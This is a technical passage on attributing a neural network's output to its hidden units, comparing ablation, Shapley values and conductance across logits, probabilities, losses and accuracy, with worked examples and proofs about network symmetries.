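The axioms describe a fair way to divide a payoff, but an explanation may not need to be fair. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why scores for input features should add up to a total, particularly when features interact, and why they should depend on every submodel. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a neuron's value of 80 as about 23% of a performance of 337. This interpretation works less well when some scores are negative, as in the accuracy example, where the scores of units 1 and 2 add up to 90 points but the total is 80.

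Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms as a condition of fairness, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the result is not unique without it. For example, a rule that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among all the other units satisfies every axiom except additivity. In the accuracy example, this rule would give each unit 26.7 points, including unit 3, which never raises accuracy.

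Kumar and colleagues also argue that people prefer some causes to others, while the Shapley value averages over all of them. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People tend to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. The Shapley value gives the same ranking, which weakens the objection. If v is 1 when the beetle grows long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Kumar and colleagues can still object to dividing a single outcome into fractions at all.

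A more damaging problem is that the scores depend on what counts as one unit. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate of one input feature changes the scores of the other features, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Duplicating a hidden unit has a similar effect. In the two-unit network with a bias of −1.5, each unit has a term of 2 and scores 1/2. Splitting the second unit into two copies, each with half its output weight, doesn't change the function the network computes. But each copy has a term of only 1, and one copy alone no longer produces a "yes". The first unit's score therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although its activation and output weight are the same as before.

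## What additivity at the output layer guarantees

Splitting the second unit changed the first unit's Shapley value because the value function was a yes-or-no answer. If the value function is the logit, the first unit scores 2 both before and after the split. The logit is a sum over the hidden units, so switching a unit on adds the same amount regardless of which other units are on. This additivity removes most of the differences between the four scores.

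### Why the four scores agree

Write h′_j for unit j's baseline activation, and suppose that every method uses the same one. On the logit, all four scores then equal

v_j × (h_j(x) − h′_j).

The output term for hidden unit j, v_j h_j(x), implicitly uses a baseline of zero, since it equals v_j × (h_j(x) − 0). For any other baseline activation h′_j, the matching quantity is the change in the term, v_j h_j(x) − v_j h′_j.

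Ablating unit j replaces v_j h_j(x) with v_j h′_j and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Subtracting the ablated logit from the original cancels the bias and all the other terms, so the difference is v_j × (h_j(x) − h′_j).

For the Shapley value, the logit when only the units in S are active is

b + Σ_(i in S) v_i h_i(x) + Σ_(i not in S) v_i h′_i.

Switching on unit j moves its term from the second sum to the first, which adds v_j × (h_j(x) − h′_j). This amount doesn't depend on S, so unit j's Shapley value, which averages it over all orders, is the same amount.

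For conductance, the baseline activation is the unit's activation on the baseline input, h′_j = h_j(x′). For the logit, the gradient in the short formula that Shrikumar and colleagues derived is v_j at every point of the path, so it comes out of the integral:

Cond_j = v_j × ∫₀¹ (dh_j/dα) dα = v_j × (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)).

Integrated gradients can be complete even though ReLU is not differentiable at zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves completeness for functions that have a bounded slope and are differentiable at almost every point on the path. Along a straight line, a ReLU unit reaches its kink at most once, unless its weighted sum is zero all the way along. In that case, its activation never changes, and its conductance is zero whatever slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero.

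In their paper on conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a network whose output is a × f1 + b × f2. The conductances of the two hidden units are a × (f1(x) − f1(x′)) and b × (f2(x) − f2(x′)). They call this a sanity check, because anyone would expect this answer when everything above the hidden layer is linear.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that removing one input at a time, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give exact Shapley values for the input features of a linear model with a zero baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that each method gives an input's coefficient times its value. The output layer is a linear model whose inputs are the hidden activations, so the same result applies to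 hidden units.

Ablation, the Shapley value and conductance agree as long as the output is additive across hidden units. If each activation passed through its own smooth function q_j before entering the sum, the three methods would all give unit j the value q_j(h_j(x)) − q_j(h′_j).

Zeroing a unit and computing its conductance are guaranteed to give the same attribution only if both use the same baseline. In the example network at (2, 1), zeroing unit 2 lowers the logit by 3, but the unit's conductance from the reference input (1, 1) is 0 because its activation is 1 at both inputs.

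### A check on the example network

With (0, 0) as the baseline input, all three baseline activations are zero, so the ablation scores at (2, 1) equal the output terms, which are 4, 3 and −3.

Conductance gives the same scores, and unit 3's late start on the path makes no difference.

The Shapley value of unit 3 averages over four sets of other active units:

| Other active units | Logit without unit 3 | Logit with unit 3 | Change |
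|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

When the value function was accuracy, the same unit's effect ranged from 0 to −40 percentage points. A unit's effect on the logit is the same regardless of which other units are present, so it doesn't need to be averaged.

### What follows

Several properties that are hard to obtain in general come free on the logit:

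- There are no interactions. The effect of having two units, minus the effects of each alone, is zero for every pair. This holds even in the two-unit networks where the same calculation for the yes-or-no answer gave −1 and +1.
- A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Removing units 1 and 3 together lowers the example logit by 4 − 3 = 1, from 3 to 2.
- The scores are complete, since the sum of v_j × (h_j(x) − h′_j) over all units is the actual logit minus the baseline logit.
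- One forward pass gives exact Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at 20 to 25 players in general. On a logit, 10,000 hidden units need 10,000 multiplications.
- The same formula works for every logit and, with the difference between two output weights in place of v_j, for every difference between logits.
- Conductance no longer depends on the path. Moving x1 first or x2 first reversed the ranking of units 1 and 2 for the probability, but for the logit both routes give 4, 3 and −3.

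Conductance would have had zero error in Shrikumar and colleagues' handwritten-digit test if the network had had only one hidden layer. The test's output, one logit minus the average logit, is a weighted sum of logits, so the scores of any group of neurons would have added up to the effect of resetting the whole group. The large errors they reported came from the non-linear layers between the neurons and the output.

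If two methods disagree about a logit in a shallow network, either they use different baselines or one of the programs has a bug. Getting the same ranking from a second method adds no evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

### Adding up sine waves

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) showed the effect of additivity on signals that change over time. They generated 30 sine waves with different frequencies and amplitudes, fed them into an imaginary neuron, and used Shapley values to divide the neuron's output among the waves at each moment.

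Each wave's contribution was the wave itself when the neuron only added the waves, and twice the wave when the neuron also doubled the sum. Both results follow from the proof, because the waves correspond to activations in a shallow network and the doubling corresponds to an output weight of 2.

In the third case, the neuron passed the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The contributions still added up to the output, but they no longer had the shape of the waves. They also did not match the result of applying tanh to each wave separately.

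When the output is the tanh of the sum of two signals, each signal's contribution depends on the other's value. If both equal 1, the output is tanh(2) = 0.964, and by symmetry each contributes 0.482. If the first equals 1 and the second equals −1, the output is 0 and the first contributes 0.762.

Fakhar and colleagues then studied a recurrent network, in which the hidden units feed into one another, and found a unit whose activity was almost flat but whose contribution was large. They attribute such mismatches to what happens downstream of the unit. In a network with one hidden layer, only a unit's output weight lies between it and the logit, so its contribution over time always has the same shape as its activation, apart from scale, sign and a constant shift.

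### A linear probe on a language model

The same algebra covers any readout that is a weighted sum. A common one is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a larger model's internal activations. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained one to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its inputs were 32,768 features that an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, extracted from layer 7 of the language model GPT-2 Small. Before the sigmoid, the probe's output is a bias plus a weighted sum of these features, so the features correspond to a shallow network's hidden activations and the probe's weights to its output weights.

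They scored the features with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, as well as with integrated gradients and gradient times the change in input. For the linear probe, all three reduce to

w_j × (x_j − μ_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j its activation and μ_j its average activation over 100 training sentences. The largest difference between the methods was about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and their rankings were identical. Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this as a check on their code and not as a finding, which is the right way to read it. When they replaced the linear probe with one that had 32 hidden ReLU units, the rank correlations between the three methods fell to between 0.42 and 0.80.

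Agreement with ablation was weak, even for the linear probe. The ablation effect was the change in the "wonderful" logit minus the "awful" logit after setting a feature to zero inside GPT-2 and running the rest of the model. For 20 randomly chosen features, the rank correlation between the scores and the ablation effects was −0.05 for size and −0.16 for direction, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

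This doesn't contradict the proof, because the scores divide up the probe's output, while the ablations measured GPT-2's logits, which the activations reach only through several more non-linear layers. If Xie and Al-Moubayed had set a feature to μ_j and measured the probe's output, the agreement would have been perfect. They chose GPT-2's logits to find out whether the features matter to the language model itself. The weak agreement suggests that a probe's scores are a poor guide to that.

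Averaging w_j × (x_j − μ_j) over 2,000 held-out sentences also causes a problem, because it gives the weight times the difference between two averages of the same feature. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so this difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. The average scores could therefore hardly have predicted the direction of any effect. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem. Among the features active in a given sentence, these scores had an average rank correlation with the ablation effects of 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction, which is better but still weak.

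A larger test used all 116 features that passed a filter, and added a fixed amount to each feature instead of removing it. The average scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction, while the probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. This advantage for the weights would be expected if the rest of the model were roughly linear, because adding a fixed positive amount to an input changes a weighted sum in the direction of that input's weight, whatever the input's current value.

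### Large scores that cancel

Exact scores can still mislead. Suppose the example network gains two more hidden units:

h4 = ReLU(x1), with output weight 50

h5 = ReLU(x1), with output weight −50

At (2, 1) their terms are 100 and −100. By any of the four scores, they are by far the most important units in the network, yet their terms cancel on every input. Completeness doesn't reveal this, because 4 + 3 − 3 + 100 − 100 is still 4. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) calls such units a zero-neuron group. A group can have more than two units, as long as they have the same incoming weights and bias and their output weights sum to zero.

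The individual scores are correct, since removing unit 4 alone would lower the logit from 3 to −97. This is the opposite of the problem redundancy causes for ablation, where removing either unit alone has little effect but removing both has a large one. The remedy here is to score the two units as a group, which for the logit only requires adding their scores, but one first has to notice that they belong together.

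Penalising large weights during training discourages such pairs. Units 4 and 5 add 5,002 to the sum of squared weights and don't reduce the error, so a network that minimises the error plus the penalty can't contain them. Theiss and colleagues prove a more general result for ReLU networks. Under certain conditions, in the version of a network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases, every active hidden unit is of a kind that the network's function requires, though there may be several copies of the same unit.

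### Splitting a unit

Unit 1 of the example network has an output weight of 2 and a term of 4 at (2, 1). Replacing it with two copies, each with an output weight of 1, leaves the logit unchanged on every input. But each copy has a term of 2, so unit 2, with a term of 3, now ranks first.

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make such a split. The first copies the incoming weights and divides the output weight, equally or unequally. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, would give terms of 3.6 and 0.4. The second works for ReLU units. It divides the incoming weights and bias and copies the output weight, so with an equal split each half has an activation of 1 and an output weight of 2. An equal split gives two terms of 2 with either method.

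The shares can even be negative. Copies with output weights of 10 and −8 have terms of 20 and −16, and also leave the logit unchanged. Only the total of 4 is fixed. Splitting a unit is still guaranteed not to change the logit scores of the others.

Unlike a cancelling pair, an even split does not increase a penalty on squared weights. With an incoming weight and an output weight of √2 each, unit 1 computes the same function as two copies whose weights all equal 1. The squared weights add up to 4 in both cases, so training cannot reduce the penalty by merging the copies.

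There is some evidence that training produces splits. Sareen and colleagues trained a three-unit network to reproduce the outputs of a two-unit one, then measured the curvature of the loss around the solution. The curvature matched the prediction for a network with a split unit to within 0.2%.

### The same function from different units

Splits and cancelling pairs add units to a network. It is also possible to replace the units altogether, because a ReLU and its mirror image differ by a straight line:

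ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses this to build two three-unit networks in which every output weight is 1:

f = −6 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1)

f = −10 + ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1)

By the identity above, the first network's output minus the second's is (x1 + x2 − 2) + (−x1 − 1) + (−x2 − 1) + 4, which is zero, so the two networks compute the same function. But at the input (0, 0), every unit in the first has a term of 0, while the terms in the second are 2, 1 and 1.

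The example network can be rewritten too, with five units instead of three. Replacing each unit with its mirror image leaves a remainder of 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.5. The constant goes into the output bias, which becomes 0.5, and two more ReLU units compute 0.5x1 + 1.5x2. The table gives the scores at (2, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline input.

| Hidden unit | Activation at (0, 0) | Activation at (2, 1) | Output weight | Score |
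|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x2) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(0.5x1 + 1.5x2) | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU(−0.5x1 − 1.5x2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The scores still add up to 4, and all four methods still agree on each score when they use these baseline activations. But the counterparts of units 1 and 2 now score zero, and the counterpart of unit 3 scores 1.5, whereas unit 3 scored −3.

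### Which changes leave the function intact

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two changes that can be made to any ReLU network without altering its output: reordering the hidden units and rescaling them. Reordering changes only the order in which the scores appear. Rescaling doesn't change the scores, because a rescaled unit keeps its output term. This also holds for scores measured against a baseline of zero, an average or a reference input, because the baseline activation scales along with the actual one.

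Ramakrishnan's classification for networks with one hidden layer adds only a few more. A unit with an output weight of zero can have any incoming weights. Units whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of one another can merge into one. A unit with no incoming weights contributes a constant, which can move into the output bias. The rest come from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

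Most networks allow none of these extra changes unless one adds units. Ramakrishnan gives a condition that guarantees this, and almost every choice of weights satisfies it:

- No output weight is zero.
- No unit's incoming weights and bias are a multiple of another's.
- If one multiplies each unit's incoming weights by its output weight, no selection of the resulting vectors can be added or subtracted to give zero.

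For the example network, the vectors in the last condition are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (−1.5, −1.5), and no such combination gives zero. Any other three-unit ReLU network that computes the same function must therefore have the same three units, up to order and scale, and the same scores of 4, 3 and −3. The condition fails for Ramakrishnan's pair of networks because the first network's vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero. Ramakrishnan points out that this pair contradicts a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), under which the two networks could differ only by reordering and rescaling.

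Similar results exist for other activation functions. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) builds on conditions that Sussmann gave in 1992 for when a tanh network could compute the same function with fewer hidden units. If none of these conditions holds, the function determines the hidden units up to their order and signs.

These results are more reassuring for small networks than for large ones. A network with more units than its function requires can contain split units, cancelling pairs and rewritten units, and networks used in practice are often much larger than necessary. Even without spare units, training can arrive at different solutions to the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that solve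 the task with different functions.

### Scores belong to a network, not to its function

Many researchers require a method to give input features the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. Shrikumar and colleagues list it among the properties that conductance inherits from integrated gradients. Conductance has this property if only the layers above the scored units change, but it can't if the hidden layer itself changes, as in the five-unit version of the example network.

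Conductance shares this limitation with the other three scores, and it is not a fault. A hidden unit's contribution depends on how the network computes its output, so two networks that compute the same output differently should give different scores. A high score should not be treated as a fact about the task, since a unit may rank first only because training happened not to split it into several units.

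Some of this arbitrariness is easy to remove by summing the scores of all units whose incoming weights and biases are positive multiples of one another. Splitting a unit or adding a cancelling pair does not change this total. Ramakrishnan supplies a short program that merges such units. Units in a trained network will rarely match exactly, so one has to decide how similar two units must be to be merged.

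Rewriting with mirror images is harder to undo, but it preserves the places where the function bends. A ReLU unit bends the logit along the line where its weighted sum is zero. Theiss and colleagues prove that the total bend along each such line is the same in every network that these changes can produce. In both versions of the example network, the slope of the logit in x1 rises by 2 as x1 crosses zero. The function determines the size of that rise but not whether the unit responsible is active to the left or right of the line, and the unit's score at (2, 1) depends on which side it is.

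## When the output is a probability, a loss or an accuracy

A hidden unit has the same effect on the logit whichever other units are on, so the four scores agree. Applying a sigmoid to the logit makes them disagree, even though the sigmoid has no weights.

Take unit 3 of the example network at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero. Switching it on always lowers the logit by 3. Its effect on the probability of "yes" varies:

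| Other active units | Probability without unit 3 | Probability with unit 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.269 | 0.018 | −0.251 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.500 | −0.453 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.269 | −0.612 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.998 | 0.953 | −0.045 |

The sigmoid is steep near a logit of 0 and flat far from it. The other units determine where on this curve we subtract the unit's contribution of 3, so they affect how much the probability changes. Hidden units in one layer never feed into one another, so this interaction comes entirely from choosing to measure the probability instead of the logit.

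To see when this happens, let g be the function that turns the logit into the measured quantity, and let t be the logit with some set of units on. The interaction between two further units, with terms c_i and c_j, is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone:

g(t + c_i + c_j) − g(t + c_i) − g(t + c_j) + g(t).

Among increasing functions g, only a straight line makes this zero for every t and every pair of terms. If both terms are positive, the sign depends on how g curves. The sigmoid curves upwards below a logit of 0, where two positive terms reinforce each other, and flattens out above 0, where each reduces the other's effect.

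### Three scores for each measure

Ablation and the Shapley value use the same effects but weight them differently. Ablation puts all its weight on the case where every other unit is on, which gives unit 3 a score of −0.045. The Shapley value weights the four rows above by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives −0.276. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), which is about scoring training data, places both methods in one family.

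The next table shows the same calculation for three measures. For the loss, "yes" is the correct answer, and a positive score means the unit lowers the loss. The answer counts as 1 if the logit is above 0 and as 0 otherwise. Conductance starts from the input (0, 0).

| Measure and score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, all four scores | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Probability, ablation | 0.684 | 0.453 | −0.045 | 1.091 |
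| Probability, Shapley | 0.556 | 0.404 | −0.276 | 0.684 |
| Probability, conductance | 0.556 | 0.417 | −0.290 | 0.684 |
| Loss, ablation | 1.265 | 0.645 | −0.046 | 1.863 |
| Loss, Shapley | 1.418 | 1.069 | −1.222 | 1.265 |
| Loss, conductance | 0.913 | 0.685 | −0.334 | 1.265 |
| Answer, ablation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Answer, Shapley | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 | 1 |

The Shapley values add up to the full rise in the probability, 0.684, and so do the conductances, but the ablation scores don't. There is no conductance row for the answer because the answer's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

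Unit 1's Shapley value and conductance are nearly identical for the probability, but the rows for the loss show that this is a coincidence. Ignoring signs, unit 3 has a smaller Shapley value than unit 2 for the probability (0.276 against 0.404) but a larger one for the loss (1.222 against 1.069). The order changes because a loss has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't fall below 0. With only unit 3 on, the prediction is confidently wrong and the loss is 4.02, which greatly lowers unit 3's score.

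### The order that survives

In every row of the table, unit 1 scores at least as high as unit 2, and unit 2 scores higher than unit 3, the same order as their output terms. On a single input with a single baseline, ablation and the Shapley value always keep the signed order of the output terms for any measure that increases with one logit.

Suppose c_i is greater than c_j. (If the baseline isn't zero, c_i and c_j are the terms' changes from the baseline.) Ablating unit i leaves a logit of f − c_i, which is lower than the f − c_j left by ablating unit j. Since g is increasing, the measured quantity is also lower after ablating unit i, so unit i has the higher ablation score.

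The Shapley value needs a slightly longer argument. For any set C of other units, the logit with C and i on is higher than the logit with C and j on, and so

v(C ∪ {i}) > v(C ∪ {j}).

Game theorists call this relation between two players desirability, and *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) describes a line of research on which power indices respect it. To show that the Shapley value does, pair each order of switching on the units with the order in which i and j have swapped places. Then compare what i adds in the first order with what j adds in the second:

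- If i comes before j in the first order, some set C precedes i there, and the same set precedes j in the second. Both start from v(C), and i reaches the higher value.
- If i comes after j in the first order, the units before it are C and j. In the second order, the units before j are C and i. Both finish at v(C ∪ {i, j}), but i starts from the lower value, so it adds more.

Unit i adds more in every pair of orders, so its average is higher. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same swap to prove a similar property. The signs also follow, because adding an imaginary unit with a term of zero doesn't change the other units' scores, and any unit with a positive term must score above it.

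If g has flat stretches, units with very different terms can have equal Shapley values, but their order can't reverse. For example, with terms of 10, 1 and 1 and a bias of −11.5, the answer is "yes" only when all three units are on, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Kumar and colleagues object to this kind of even split when they call the Shapley value conceptually limited for non-additive models.

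*Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (Li and Cui, 2019) gives an example in which a ReLU is applied to the sum of three terms, −1, 4 and −3, and a bias of −1. The output is 0 both with no terms and with all three. The Shapley values are −1/6, 4/3 and −7/6, which are nonzero because the second term alone would produce an output of 3. The ablation scores are 0, 0 and −2. In both sets, a larger term never gets a lower score than a smaller one.

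#### What the result leaves out

Only the signed order of the units is guaranteed to stay the same, and their order by size can change. Units 2 and 3 have terms of the same size, 3 and −3, but scores of different sizes. A small change to the network is enough to reverse the order. If unit 3's output weight were −2, its term would be −4, larger in size than unit 2's term of 3. But for the probability, unit 2's score would be larger in size than unit 3's under both ablation (0.612 and −0.117) and Shapley values (0.434 and −0.367).

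The result also fails for averages over several inputs. Suppose unit A has terms of 10 and 0 on two inputs, unit B has a term of 4 on both, and there is no bias. Unit A has the larger average term, 5 against 4. For the probability, however, B has the larger average ablation score, 0.241 against 0.009, and the larger average Shapley value, 0.362 against 0.129. Most of A's term of 10 has little effect because the probability on that input is already close to 1.

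The proof also doesn't cover a baseline that averages the network's output over many replacement values. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, use such a baseline for a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of two independent, normally distributed features, plus a bias. This model is mathematically the same as an output layer with two hidden units. They score each feature for the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. When both features equal their means and the bias is positive, both score zero for the log-odds but above zero for the probability and the decision.

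A simpler case shows how this happens. Let the logit be 2 + c, where c is −3, 0 or 3 with equal chance, and score an input with c = 0. Since c equals its average, the score for the logit is 0. The probability is 0.881, but its average over the three values of c is 0.714, because lowering the logit by 3 reduces the probability much more than raising it by 3 increases it. The score for the probability is therefore 0.166. Setting the unit to its average activation would give a score of 0 for both the logit and the probability, as follows from the proof.

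### Conductance can reverse the order

Conductance has no such guarantee, even on one input with one baseline. Consider a network with one input x, no bias and two hidden units:

h_A = ReLU(2x − 1), with output weight 5

h_B = ReLU(x), with output weight 4

As x moves from 0 to 1, both activations go from 0 to 1, so the terms are 5 and 4. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9999.

| Score for the probability | Unit A | Unit B |
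|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Shapley value | 0.256 | 0.244 |
| Conductance | 0.085 | 0.415 |

Unit A is off until x reaches 0.5. By then unit B has raised the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.881, so B gets credit for the whole rise of 0.381. Over the second half of the path, A's term grows at a rate of 10 and B's at a rate of 4. Dividing the remaining rise of 0.119 in that ratio gives A 0.085 and B another 0.034.

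For a function g of the logit, the short formula for conductance becomes

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ g′(f) × v_j × (dh_j/dα) dα.

Each piece of a unit's term counts in proportion to the slope of g where that piece is added. A unit that turns on late, after the sigmoid has flattened, therefore gets little credit however large its term. This is reasonable if x really did rise gradually from 0 to 1, because unit B would then have caused most of the change in the output. But if the network only ever received x = 1, the order in which the pieces are added is a result of the chosen path.

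Along a straight line between activations, timing no longer matters because all the terms change in proportion. Each unit's score is therefore its term times a common factor, the change in g divided by the change in the logit. For the example network at (2, 1), this factor is 0.684/4 = 0.171. The scores keep the order of the terms by sign and by size, but add no information about the units beyond what the terms already give.

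### Should one score the probability at all?

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which describes the current version of DeepLIFT, advises against attributing the probability directly. Suppose the logit is the sum of two activations, both zero at the baseline. If the first activation is 50 and the second is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first unit's contribution is 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1 and each unit contributes 0.25, so the first unit's score halves even though its activation has doubled. The paper therefore computes contributions to the logit. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) makes the same recommendation because probabilities are not additive, whereas logits often are.

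The advice to score units on the logit is good for comparing a unit across inputs, which was Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's concern, but it is less convincing as a general rule. When both activations are 100, there is only 0.5 of probability to divide, and two units that contribute equally should get 0.25 each. A score of 100 for each unit on the logit is also correct, but it doesn't show that the second 100 added almost nothing to the probability.

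Kumar and Chandran give an example where the right measure depends on how the output is used. A bank can use a credit model's probability to estimate how many borrowers will default, and the model's yes-or-no decision to accept or reject an application. An applicant who asks why the bank refused is asking about the decision. They also warn that scores based on the decision jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

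### More than two possible answers

With a softmax, a unit's output term can overstate its effect on the probabilities. A unit that adds the same amount c to every logit changes no probability, because a factor of e^c cancels in the softmax, but its output term for every answer is c, which may be very large.

An early account of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, deals with this by subtracting from each output weight the unit's average weight over all the answers. The 2017 paper does the same with the contributions:

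c′_kj = c_kj − (1/K) Σ_m c_mj,

where K is the number of answers and c_kj is unit j's term for answer k. A unit with terms of 5, 5 and 2 for three answers then has scores of 1, 1 and −2, and a unit with terms of 5, 5 and 5 scores zero throughout. The handwritten-digit test of conductance by Shrikumar and colleagues used the largest logit minus the average logit for this reason.

Subtracting the class mean removes the part of a term that can't affect the probabilities. The remainder compares the unit's effect on one answer with its average effect on all the answers, including ones that the network would never give. Suppose there are three answers, and the third has a bias of −10 while the others have none. Unit A has terms of 1, 1 and −2, and unit B has terms of 0.9, −1.8 and 0.9. Both sets already average zero. Unit A has the higher score for the first answer, but removing it lowers that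 answer's probability by only 0.00004, because unit A adds the same amount to the second answer, the only other one with a non-negligible probability. Removing unit B instead lowers the first answer's probability from 0.937 to 0.5.

The order-preservation result doesn't generally apply here, because the probability depends on more than one logit. It does apply when there are only two answers, since the probability is then the sigmoid of the difference between two logits, and subtracting the class mean gives exactly half of each unit's term in that difference. With many answers, it is often better to score the difference between the chosen answer and its closest rival than the distance from the mean. For comparing the chosen answer with all the others at once, subtracting the probability-weighted average of the unit's terms works better than subtracting the plain average, at least for small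 changes.

### Squared error

Squared error is non-linear, but its Shapley values have a simple exact formula. Suppose again that training has found the least-squares output weights and bias. Then E[r c_j] = 0 for every unit j, where r = y − f is the residual.

If only the units in S are on, the others' terms are missing from the output and go into the residual. The error is then

E[(r + Σ_(i not in S) c_i)²] = E[r²] + E[(Σ_(i not in S) c_i)²],

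because the cross terms vanish. Now switch on unit j while the units in some set R are still off. The error falls by

E[c_j²] + 2 Σ_(i in R) E[c_j c_i].

Across all orders, any other unit i is still off at that moment exactly half the time, since i is as likely to come after j as before it. The half cancels the 2, and the average is

φ_j = E[c_j²] + Σ_(i ≠ j) E[c_j c_i] = E[c_j (f − b)].

The first part, E[c_j²], is the ablation score for squared error at such a fit. The rest is the overlap between unit j's term and the other units' terms. One pass over the data gives every score without sampling.

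*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the equivalent result for investments. If the value of a set of assets is the variance of its total return, the Shapley value of each asset is the covariance of its own return with the total. An asset that offsets the others gets a negative share of the variance. For hidden units, the formula becomes a covariance if the baseline is each unit's average activation instead of zero.

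On the five inputs used earlier, with the example network's own logits as the targets, the formula gives:

| Hidden unit | Ablation score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −3.45 |
| Total | 12.45 | 8.25 |

The Shapley values sum to 8.25, the error with no units on, as they should. Unit 3 has a negative Shapley value but a positive score by the other method. It cancels part of what units 1 and 2 add, so it lowers the error by 2.25 when switched on last, but raises it from 8.25 to 17.40 when switched on first, with nothing to cancel. Ghorbani and Zou improved a face-recognition model by removing filters with negative Shapley values, but here the same rule would remove unit 3, which is necessary for a perfect fit.

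Because the formula is linear in c_j, splitting a unit into copies divides its score among the copies and leaves every other score unchanged. Shapley values for a yes-or-no answer lack this convenient property. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove the counterpart for variances, that merging assets adds their scores, and show by example that it can fail for standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances.

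#### When two units overlap

Suppose a network has three units and is again at a least-squares fit. The terms of units 1 and 2 each have a mean square of 1, and their overlap, E[c_1 c_2], is 0.9. Unit 3's term has a mean square of 1.2 and doesn't overlap with either.

| Hidden unit | Ablation, weights fixed | Ablation, remaining output weights refitted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
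| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ablation ranks unit 3 first, and the Shapley value ranks it last. Units 1 and 2 have high Shapley values because together they supply most of the output. But each can largely replace the other once its output weight has adjusted, so losing one of them would hardly matter, as the refitted column shows. The last column shows where the fit comes from, while the middle one is more useful for making the network smaller.

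### Accuracy and spare units

The disagreement is starker for accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is always "yes", the output bias is −1.5 and every output weight is 2. On 80% of inputs, units 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 and unit 3 has an activation of 0. On the other 20%, only unit 3 is active, with an activation of 1. Any one active unit brings the logit to at least 0.5, so the network answers "yes".

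| Hidden unit | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing either unit 1 or unit 2 alone changes nothing, because the other still covers the same inputs. Removing unit 3 loses 20% of the answers, so unit 3 ranks first by removal. The Shapley value instead divides the 80% equally between units 1 and 2, giving each 40%, so unit 3 again drops to last.

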